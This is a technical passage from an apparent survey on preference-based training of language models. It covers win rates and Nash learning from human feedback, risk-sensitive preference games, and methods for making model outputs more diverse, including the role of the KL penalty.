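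Separate judges can reveal some of these errors. The CVaR version of RAD did worse under GPT-4o-mini's evaluation than under the training cost model's, while the value-at-risk version did better. Liu and colleagues suggest asking people to rate a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the ratings of the worst ones. With 64 responses per prompt, as in their automatic tests, this would be expensive, but it would measure the quantity that the method is designed to improve. For harms much rarer than one in 64 responses, a developer would still need a way to find harmful responses for people to rate.

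## Can policies be ranked by how often one beats the other?

Pairwise comparisons reveal little about how bad the worst responses are, but they do show which of two responses people prefer. Some researchers therefore rank policies without scoring responses at all. They use the *win rate*, the probability that people prefer a random response from one policy to a random response from another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it for a single prompt as

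P(π ≻ π′) = Σ Σ π(y) P(y ≻ y′) π′(y′)

The sums run over all pairs of responses, and P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, with ties counting as half. For many prompts, the win rate is the average of the win rates on each prompt. The formula is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in each policy's probabilities when the other policy is fixed.

### Wins without sizes

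In the running example, policy A always causes a harm of 1, while policy C causes a harm of 100 in 1% of its responses and none otherwise. C's win rate against A is 99%, and it would stay 99% if the rare harm were 2 or 2 million. But with the harm at 100, A second-order dominates C, so every risk-averse evaluator finds A at least as good.

Noisy judgements add a little information about the size of the harms. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with reward equal to minus the harm, a harmless response from C beats A's response 73% of the time and a harmful one practically never does, so C wins 72% of comparisons overall. Making the rare harm a thousand times worse hardly changes this, because C already loses nearly every comparison in which it occurs.

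Averaging over prompts causes the same problem. In an earlier example, one model corrected a critical medical error and another slightly improved two other answers. If people always pick the better answer, the first model loses two of the three comparisons.

A policy's win rate against a fixed opponent is an ordinary expected utility, where a response's utility is its chance of beating a random response from that opponent. The choice of opponent therefore determines which differences between policies affect the win rate. A and B each beat C only when C causes a harm of 100, so both have a win rate of 1% against it. A benchmark that used C as its reference model would give A and B the same score, although B causes twice as much harm as A.

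### Dominance guarantees at least half the wins

First-order dominance, unlike second-order dominance, does guarantee a win rate of at least one half if the two responses are independent. Let X and Y be their scores, with higher scores better, and suppose that X first-order dominates Y. A response with score t beats a random response from the second policy with probability

g(t) = P(Y < t) + ½ P(Y = t)

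The function g never falls as t rises, so the dominance theorem applies with g as the utility function. If Y′ is another independent draw from the second policy, the theorem gives E g(X) ≥ E g(Y′). The left side is the first policy's win rate, and the right side is the second policy's win rate against itself, which is one half by symmetry. The same proof works for noisy judgements if a higher score always raises the chance of winning.

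The proof needs independence, and pooling scores from different prompts breaks it, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt:

| Score | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New policy | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The new policy's pooled scores are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so it is better at every quantile, but it loses on two prompts out of three.

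The converse of the theorem is false even for one prompt. C beats A 99% of the time without dominating it.

### Cycles among policies

Win rates can also fail to produce a ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example with three policies in which everyone agrees on the score of every response. Each policy gives responses with three possible scores, all equally likely. The scores are 2, 4 and 9 for the first policy, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third.

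| Comparison | Winning pairs out of nine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2-4-9 against 1-6-8 | 2 and 4 beat 1; 9 beats all three | 5/9 |
| 1-6-8 against 3-5-7 | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats all three | 5/9 |
| 3-5-7 against 2-4-9 | 3 beats 2; 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

Each policy beats the next about 56% of the time, so the win rate is not transitive. All three have an average score of 5, so average reward ranks them equally. A risk-averse evaluator would choose 3-5-7, which second-order dominates the other two because it has the highest worst score and the highest average over its two worst scores. However, 3-5-7 loses to 1-6-8 about 56% of the time.

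A developer who replaces a model whenever a new one wins most comparisons could therefore end up with a worse model. Suppose the developer starts with 2-4-9 and replaces it with 3-5-7, then with 1-6-8, and then with a policy whose scores are 1.9, 3.9 and 8.9. Each new policy beats the one it replaces with probability 5/9, but the last is worse than the first at every quantile.

Cycles can also come from disagreement between people. Munos and colleagues get such a cycle by treating the same nine numbers as three people's scores for three responses.

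### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a theory that allows such cycles. Instead of giving each response its own utility, it gives each pair of responses a number φ(y, y′) for how strongly a person prefers the first to the second. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(y, y′) = −φ(y′, y), which is the meaning of *skew-symmetric*. A person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

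Σ Σ p(y) φ(y, y′) q(y′) > 0

Expected utility is the special case φ(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). Ranking by win rate is the case φ(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y), which Halpern and colleagues call the majority margin.

Fishburn's theory allows people to take the size of a difference into account. If φ is the cube of the difference in harm, C gains 0.99 × 1³ against A and loses 0.01 × 99³, or about 9,700, so A is clearly better. C ranks higher by win rate because the φ used there always stays between −1 and 1.

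The theory does not require transitivity but keeps a form of linearity. If two policies each beat the same opponent, any mixture of them beats it too. The theory also satisfies betweenness, the property described earlier for mixtures of equally good policies.

Full independence fails because mixing two policies with the same third policy can reverse which one wins more often. The 2-4-9 policy beats 1-6-8, but if a company sends half of each policy's requests to 3-5-7 instead, the mixture containing 2-4-9 wins only 35/72, or 48.6%, of comparisons. Most of these comparisons involve 3-5-7, which beats 2-4-9 and loses to 1-6-8.

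### A policy that nothing beats

Even when policies form a cycle, a developer who can mix them can always find a mixture that no other policy beats more than half the time. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a game where two players each choose a policy and receive its win rate against the other's, let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee. By the theorem, v is also the lowest win rate to which the opponent can hold that player. The game is the same for both players, so the opponent can also guarantee v, which holds the player to 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

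When both players use a policy with this guarantee, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither can gain by switching. For the cycle above, an equal mixture of the three policies has this guarantee. Its win rate against each of them is the average of 1/2, 5/9 and 4/9, which is one half. Social choice theorists call this kind of solution a *maximal lottery*. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced it and Fishburn developed it systematically.

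The guarantee covers only how often a policy loses. If a developer can choose only among A, B, C and their mixtures, the solution is to always use C, since it beats each of the others 99% of the time.

If one response beats every other, the maximal lottery always gives that response. So when people agree on the scores and the developer can choose any policy, the game has the same solution as maximising average reward. The two objectives differ when people's preferences form a cycle or when the developer can choose only from some policies.

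Munos and colleagues give an example of the latter that fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Three responses have rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and the developer must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest average reward, 0.73, gives only the first two responses. Always giving the third response averages 0.69 but wins 50 out of 99 comparisons with that policy. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy can restrict the choice of policy in a similar way.

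Halpern and colleagues also bound how far the maximal lottery's average utility can fall below the best possible. Suppose each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula using their own rewards, which are on a common scale and multiplied by a factor k. A larger k means more consistent choices. When k is large, the best possible average utility is at most about k/2 times that of the maximal lottery, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. Fitting one reward model to everyone and maximising it without a penalty gives a worst-case ratio of at least about k.

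The guarantee weakens as choices become more consistent, because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. It also applies only to average utility, so it does not protect someone who is risk-averse about utility.

### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues apply this game to language models and call the method Nash learning from human feedback. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. They then train the policy towards the game's equilibrium, with a KL penalty on both players. The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique.

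Their main algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy πₜ against an opponent that is partly the reference policy π₀. With step size η and penalty strength β, the opponent is

π̄ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ)

and the next policy is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̄ₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π̄ₜ))

A response therefore becomes more likely if it often beats the opponent. When two players keep adapting to each other, their policies can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

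The equilibrium has the advantage of changing gradually when the population does. In one example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle over three responses. If one group has 32.3% of the people and the others have 33.8% each, maximising a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the first response. If that group grows to 34.3% and the others shrink to 32.8% each, it always gives the second. The equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time in both cases.

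Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the starting model in 98.2% of comparisons, and a model trained on average reward did so in 99.0%. But Nash-MD won 59.8% of direct comparisons between the two. Ranking both models by their results against the starting model would have given the wrong winner. The researchers caution that they didn't tune each method separately and that the experiment doesn't establish which is better.

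Their results also contain a small cycle. A variant that averages past policies beat the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time, and the reward-trained model beat a model trained only against itself 51.1% of the time, which in turn beat the averaging variant 51.2% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise. The best version of Nash-MD beat every other model, so the cycle didn't affect the choice of winner.

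Comparing every pair of responses is expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead give each response a list of numbers and calculate preferences from these lists. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

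aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

This is skew-symmetric, as in Fishburn's theory. If b is the same for every response, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. If the pairs (a, b) are three evenly spaced points on a circle, each response beats the next in a cycle. With enough numbers per response, the method can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. On data with cycles, it was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than guessing.

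### Adding risk aversion to the game

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that Nash learning can't distinguish a policy that usually wins but occasionally produces catastrophic outputs from one that never does. They propose *risk-sensitive preference games*, which replace the average win rate with a risk measure. In their main version, the value of a response y against an opponent π′ is

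V(y; π′) = R[ P(y ≻ y′) ],  with y′ drawn from π′

If R is the average, this is the ordinary win rate. R can also be CVaR, taken here over the lowest fraction α of the win probabilities, or the entropic measure, whose parameter τ sets the degree of caution.

The equilibrium has a familiar form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(V(y; π*) / β)

This is the solution to the standard training objective, with V in place of the reward. Since V depends on the policy, the algorithm has to search for a policy that satisfies this equation.

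Risk measures usually make such games harder to solve, because one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. Horwitz and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter here if adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to R. The two players' values for each response then differ only by a constant, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Both players therefore use the same policy at equilibrium, so a developer needs to train only one model. Horwitz and colleagues also prove that if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the effect of the risk measure, the equilibrium is unique and their algorithm converges to it.

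### Whose responses does the risk measure cover?

The risk measure applies to the opponent's responses. The policy's own responses still enter as an average, because the value of the whole policy is Σ π(y) V(y; π′) minus the KL penalty. Applying the method to the running example shows why this matters. Suppose people always pick the less harmful response, and ignore the penalty:

| Policy and opponent | Ordinary win rate | Value with CVaR, α = 10% |
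|---|---|---|
| A against C | 0.01 | 0 |
| C against A | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C against C | 0.50 | 0.495 |

A always gives the same response, so the risk measure has no variation to penalise when C plays against A. C's harmless responses always win, its harmful ones always lose, and its average is 0.99 for any α. When A plays against C, the risk measure removes credit for the 1% of comparisons that A wins. Risk aversion therefore lowers A's score slightly and leaves C as the equilibrium among A, B and C, so the method doesn't fix the problem that motivates it.

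Applying CVaR to the policy's own responses would help only slightly. At α = 10%, the worst tenth of C's responses still beats A 90% of the time. A would rank higher only if α were about 1% or lower. Even then, a harm of 100 would count no more than a harm of 2, so a developer who wants severity to matter also needs a payoff that grows with the harm.

The main version favours a response that does well against every response the opponent might give. Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against each of the opponent's responses. Another wins 90% of the time against four-fifths of them but only 10% of the time against the rest. The second has the higher average, 74%, but with α = 20% its value is only 10%, so the first is better. Favouring such responses could make a policy harder to beat, but it has no direct connection to harm.

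Horwitz and colleagues also describe risk measures over prompts, over the pairs of responses sampled in training, and over groups, such as annotators or categories of harm. A risk measure over groups changes the equilibrium and could protect a minority that strongly dislikes a response. The other two leave the equilibrium for each prompt unchanged and affect only how training approaches it. None of these applies a risk measure to how well the policy's own responses do.

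### What the experiments measured

Horwitz and colleagues trained Gemma-2 2B, a small open-weight model, on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They compared each trained model with eight opponents, including the starting model at several levels of randomness. A response won only if one judge preferred it and a separate cost model rated it safer.

The table gives the average win rate, in per cent, on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each of four sets. In the "conflict" set, the preferred response was not the safer one.

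| Training | Random | Conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, α = 25% | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR, α = 12.5% | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

The entropic version did best on all four sets. Both CVaR versions did slightly worse than ordinary training on the two harm sets, and the more cautious one beat the other only on severe harm, by 0.3 points. Most sets have about 100 prompts, so each figure depends on only a dozen or so of them, and the reported margins overlap.

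The comparison also mixes the effect of the risk measures with the effect of using more opponent responses, because the ordinary method in the table used one response at a time while the risk measures combined eight. Against a fairer baseline that averages over eight responses, the risk-averse models gained one to three points on safety on random prompts, and the judge preferred them just as often. The full distributions of win rates on random prompts were almost indistinguishable, but the differences were clearer on the severe-harm set. Horwitz and colleagues conclude that the method adds robustness without reducing average performance. The results support a modest version of this claim for the entropic measure.

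These tails consist of difficult prompts, not of a policy's rare responses. The researchers generated four responses to each prompt and averaged the results, so a response as rare as C's harmful one would usually not appear. Their closest measure of spread within a policy was how much the win rate varied between responses to the same prompt. It varied least for the risk-averse models, which suggests more consistent behaviour, but four responses can't show whether one in a hundred would be dangerous.

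## Can a set of outputs be good in a way no single output is?

Suppose many users ask a model for a short story about a software engineer. A story about a woman is as good an answer as an equally well-written one about a man, but a model that always writes about a man may still be worse than one that varies. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with images. A picture of a female software engineer is no better or worse than one of a male software engineer, but people can still prefer one group of pictures to another.

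Preferring variety in this way violates the independence axiom, the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery can't change a person's preference between them. Let w be the policy that always writes about a woman and m the policy that always writes about a man, with w ~ m. Then

½w + ½m ~ ½m + ½m  (by independence, since w ~ m)

½m + ½m = m

The mixture is therefore exactly as good as m. Rewards have the same limit, because if both stories have reward r, every mixture of them has an average reward of r.

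Stochastic dominance and risk measures can't favor the mixture either, because every policy that writes only these two stories always scores r, so all such policies have the same score distribution. The win rate between any two of them is one half. To prefer the mixture, a developer has to consider which responses a policy gives as well as how good each one is.

### Treating the collection as the outcome

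A defender of expected utility can reply that this describes the outcomes too narrowly. If the developer cares about all the stories together, the outcome is the whole collection. A varied collection can then have a higher utility than a uniform one, and the axioms can hold for lotteries over collections. This reply works if the developer values random choice only as a way to get a varied collection, and so would be just as happy with a system that strictly alternates between women and men.

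If a set of outputs can be good in a way no single output is, the value of a policy is no longer linear in its probabilities. Suppose a set of two stories has a utility of 1 if one is about a woman and the other about a man, and 0 otherwise. A policy that writes each story independently, about a woman with probability p and otherwise about a man, has an expected utility of 2p(1 − p). The maximum is only ½, at p = ½, because the two stories still match half the time. A system that kept track of its earlier stories could reach 1.

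Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, explain why a reward for single responses can't replace a utility for sets. One can always reward a response with the average utility of the sets it would form with other responses from the same policy, but this reward changes with the policy. In the example, a story about a woman has a reward of 1 − p, which falls as such stories become more common.

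Treating collections as outcomes greatly increases the number of outcomes. If a prompt for a story has 1,000 possible responses, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible collections of ten, ignoring order. An annotator comparing two collections has to read 20 stories to make one judgement. The developer must also decide which collection matters. Someone who asks for one story sees only that story, a teacher may print 30 for a class, and all the users together receive millions.

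### Constraining the distribution

A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by considering only a few features of the collection, such as the share of stories about women. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) does this with pointwise constraints, which every output must satisfy (such as being about sport), and distributional constraints, which apply to the outputs as a whole (such as half of them mentioning a woman).

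Each feature is a function φᵢ(y) whose average must equal a chosen target. Of all the distributions that meet the targets, the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model π₀. With distributional constraints, the solution usually has the form

p(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(y))

The researchers found the numbers λᵢ by reweighting samples from the original model until the averages matched the targets. They then trained a new model to approximate p.

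One experiment started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, 7.4% of them about women. The target was 50%, which requires multiplying the odds by 0.926 / 0.074 = 12.5, so λ is the logarithm of 12.5, or 2.53. The trained model reached about 36%. In another test, the share of biographies about science rose from 1.5% to about 20%, against a target of 40%. The formula for p meets the targets, so the shortfall comes mainly from training a model to approximate p.

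The formula has the same form as the solution to the standard training objective. If a developer gave each biography of a woman a reward of 2.53 and every other biography 0, with β = 1, the best policy would write about women exactly half the time. The KL penalty produces this balance. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only about women, so the result doesn't contradict the proof above. The required reward depends on how often the original model wrote about women, so it doesn't measure how much anyone values such a biography. If the original model had written about women 20% of the time, the same goal would have required a reward of 1.39.

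*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other measures of the distance between the model and the target. These measures lead to different policies unless the model can match the target exactly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, often gave a good balance between meeting the goal and keeping outputs diverse.

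### Comparing groups of outputs

Constraints require a developer to name the feature and choose its target. Wang and colleagues instead train on comparisons between groups of responses to the same prompt. Their main method, mDPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO). If G⁺ is the preferred group and G⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

−log s( β · mean of ρ(y) over G⁺ − β · mean of ρ(y) over G⁻ )

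where s is the logistic function and ρ(y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. With one response in each group, this is ordinary DPO. A second method, mIPO, similarly extends identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains the difference between the two terms towards a fixed value.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B had to generate random whole numbers within a range. The numbers in the preferred groups were spread evenly over the range, unlike those in the rejected groups. On 100 test prompts, mDPO gave a more even distribution than DPO 80% of the time, and mIPO gave a more even one than IPO 95% of the time.

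Another experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which strongly favoured certain genders and races when generating images of people in different occupations. Each preferred group contained six images that varied in gender and race, and the rejected groups came from the original model. The table shows the Simpson index, which is the chance that two images picked at random, with replacement, fall into different categories.

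| Simpson index | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 |

For gender, 0.110 corresponds to a 94:6 split and 0.353 to a 77:23 split. Group comparisons did best, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, achieved most of the improvement without any comparisons.

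For fiction, the researchers used KL divergence to measure how far the mix of genres was from an equal split. With groups of five, mDPO reduced the divergence from DPO's 0.170 to 0.142, and mIPO reduced it from IPO's 0.125 to 0.050. Writing quality, scored out of 14, rose from 10.6 with DPO to 11.5 with mDPO.

In these three experiments the researchers built the preferred groups to be varied, so the results show that training can make a model more diverse, but not that people prefer a more diverse model. Apart from diversity, comparing groups can also reduce the effect of labelling errors. In a test on general instructions, Wang and colleagues labelled every response from a 70-billion-parameter model as better than one from an 8-billion-parameter model, which is sometimes wrong. Comparing groups averaged out some of these errors and gave better results than comparing single responses. When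 GPT-4o labelled the data instead, groups had no advantage.

### What can an average represent?

The mDPO loss implicitly gives each group a reward equal to the average of its members' rewards. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that scoring a set this way reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. A pair with one story about a woman and one about a man always scores halfway between a pair about women and a pair about men, so it can't score higher than both.

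Suppose people always prefer the mixed pair, and each uniform pair appears equally often in the comparisons. The loss is lowest when both kinds of story have the same implied reward, which amounts to predicting that people choose between the pairs at random. The policy then keeps the reference policy's proportions. If the reference policy wrote about men 95% of the time, the trained policy will too, even though people always preferred the mixed pair.

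If the rejected groups all come from a model that writes mostly about men, training on the loss raises the share of women. But as long as each preferred group contains more women than the rejected one, the loss keeps falling as the policy writes about women more often, even beyond 50%. In the experiment with random numbers, the researchers added a term that rewards the model for imitating the preferred groups. They did this to stop it from producing numbers outside the range, but the term also has its optimum at the preferred distribution, unlike the comparison term.

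The limit arises because Wang and colleagues assume that the model generates each response independently. They begin with a reward for whole groups that can take any form. Under the independence assumption, though, a group's log-probability is the sum of its members' log-probabilities, which makes the group's implied reward additive.

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) also compares sets, but has the same limit. It gives each response a positive strength and adds up the strengths in each set, so a mixed pair again falls midway between the uniform pairs. The method is meant to learn from many individually scored responses at once, not to capture a preference for variety.

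### Rewarding the whole set

Representing a preference for variety requires a score that doesn't split into separate scores for each response. Hamid and colleagues use a *polychromic objective*:

f(y₁, …, yₙ) = [average of r(yᵢ)] × d(y₁, …, yₙ)

Here d measures the diversity of the set, and both factors run from 0 to 1. If all the stories are equally good, a varied set scores higher.

Orney and colleagues adapted this objective to language models. Their algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, forms smaller sets from them and scores each set. It then rewards each response according to how far the sets containing it score above the average set. Another language model estimates diversity by grouping the responses by reasoning strategy. On mathematics tests, the method raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, by up to 20%.

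Varying the method helps, for example, when each problem can be solved by only one of two methods and each method works on half the problems. A model that always uses the same method solves half of them, however many attempts it gets. A model that picks a method at random for each attempt also has a 50% chance of solving a problem on a single attempt, but a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts.

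The objective can also favour worse responses. Suppose diversity is the number of different approaches divided by the number of responses. Four correct answers that use the same approach score 1 × ¼ = 0.25. Replacing one with a wrong answer that uses a new approach raises the score to ¾ × ½ = 0.375. Orney and colleagues intend this, because an approach that fails at first may succeed with more training. A wrong answer does little harm when a program can pick out the correct one. But if a medical assistant gives one answer to each of four patients, the wrong answer harms the patient who receives it, and no patient benefits from the variety. *SPIRAL* (2026) also trains on rewards for whole sets, but without a separate measure of diversity.

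### How similar are the outputs now?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

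Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better comparison. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, 20–32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. In new tests with 15 models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

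When a model gives many people the same river metaphor, it can be a good answer for each person who asks once, but the repetition matters to a teacher whose whole class submits it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, so repetition can be reduced without training.

Models may also be able to describe a varied set without being able to produce one. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to reproduce how different groups of people had answered survey questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it stated the percentages in words, but 0.550 when the researchers used the probabilities it gave to each answer. Treating all answers as equally likely gave a lower error than those probabilities did, at 0.363. Meister et al. suggest passing the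 stated percentages to an external random sampler. Similarly, a developer's software could choose the engineer's gender at random and then prompt the model for the story.

### Does the KL penalty favour mixtures?

As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, the KL penalty, which the standard objective weights by β, has two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

H(π) is the *entropy* of the policy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The second part is higher when the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy often gives.

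Suppose two responses have the same reward and the reference policy gives each half the time. A policy that always gives one of them has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference, while an equal mix has a divergence of 0. The mix therefore scores β log 2 higher on the KL-regularised objective, so the objective already violates independence in favour of variety. With β = 0.1, the gain is 0.069, which under the Bradley–Terry model is the reward difference between two responses when 51.7% of annotators prefer the better one.

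The result changes if the reference policy is unbalanced. The table gives the penalty for different policies when the only choice is between one story about a woman and one about a man:

| Policy | Reference: half women, half men | Reference: 95% men |
|---|---|---|
| Half women, half men | 0 | 0.83β |
| 95% men | 0.49β | 0 |
| Always a man | 0.69β | 0.05β |
| Always a woman | 0.69β | 3.00β |

With the second reference policy, always writing about a man has a much lower penalty than an equal mixture. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) points out that when two responses have the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between them, whatever β is. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same for any number of equally good answers.

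Experiments in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) fit this pattern. They compared the penalty with replay, in which a model keeps practising correct solutions it found earlier in training. On one task where the starting model was already diverse, a strong penalty preserved much more diversity than replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model trained with the same penalty solved only 20.7% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for replay.

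A small β also makes the best policy give the higher-reward response almost every time, even when the difference in reward is modest. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer to another. If the reference policy gives both equally often, the best policy with β = 0.1 gives the preferred one 99.9999% of the time. They blame the KL penalty for this loss of diversity, which is a little misleading, because without any penalty the policy would give the preferred response 100% of the time. Their more convincing point is that raising β increases variety but also ties the model more closely to the reference policy.

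They therefore give the two parts separate weights:

maximise  E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) + β · Σ π(y | x) log π₀(y | x)

With α = 1 and an even reference policy, the trained policy gives the responses in the same 80:20 proportions as people's preferences. This could be reasonable for matters of taste, but if 20% of annotators choose a wrong answer about a drug interaction, the model would give that answer 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, and suggest noise in the data as one reason. In the dataset they used, annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons.

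GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward for good responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If 95% of the reference policy's stories are about men and β = 0.1, adding 0.1 × log 19 ≈ 0.29 to the reward for stories about women makes both kinds equally likely. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes penalising only changes in the mix of correct responses, so that the model can stop giving incorrect ones without penalty. This preserves the variety in the reference policy's correct responses, along with any imbalance among them.

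### Preference or by-product?

Developers choose β to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is reliable, not to reflect how much people value variety, so the resulting preference for mixtures is best seen as a by-product.

It also measures the wrong kind of variety, since entropy counts different wordings whether or not they express different ideas. A policy that chooses evenly among 1,000 versions of the same story about a man has an entropy of 6.9, while one that chooses evenly between a story about a woman and a story about a man has an entropy of only 0.69. The penalty also favors mixing two equally rewarded stories as much as mixing two equally rewarded descriptions of a drug dose, where consistent wording might be safer.

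Even if nobody values variety, there is one good reason to mix responses, which is to avoid the risk of harming every user at once. If two pieces of advice seem equally good but one is harmful, always giving the same one could harm everyone, like the shared faults described earlier. Mixing the two harms about half of users for certain, and a developer who is cautious about total harm would prefer that. But the value of mixing depends on the size of the possible harm, while the gain from the penalty is β log 2 whether the advice concerns a recipe or a medicine.

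A developer who wants balance therefore has to decide what should vary, in what proportions and across which outputs. Sometimes a single response can provide the variety. Slocum and colleagues imagine a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, with four answers, preferred by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. A model that samples answers in these proportions reflects the population's preferences across many users, but each user sees only one view. If the model described all four answers in one response, every user would see the full range.
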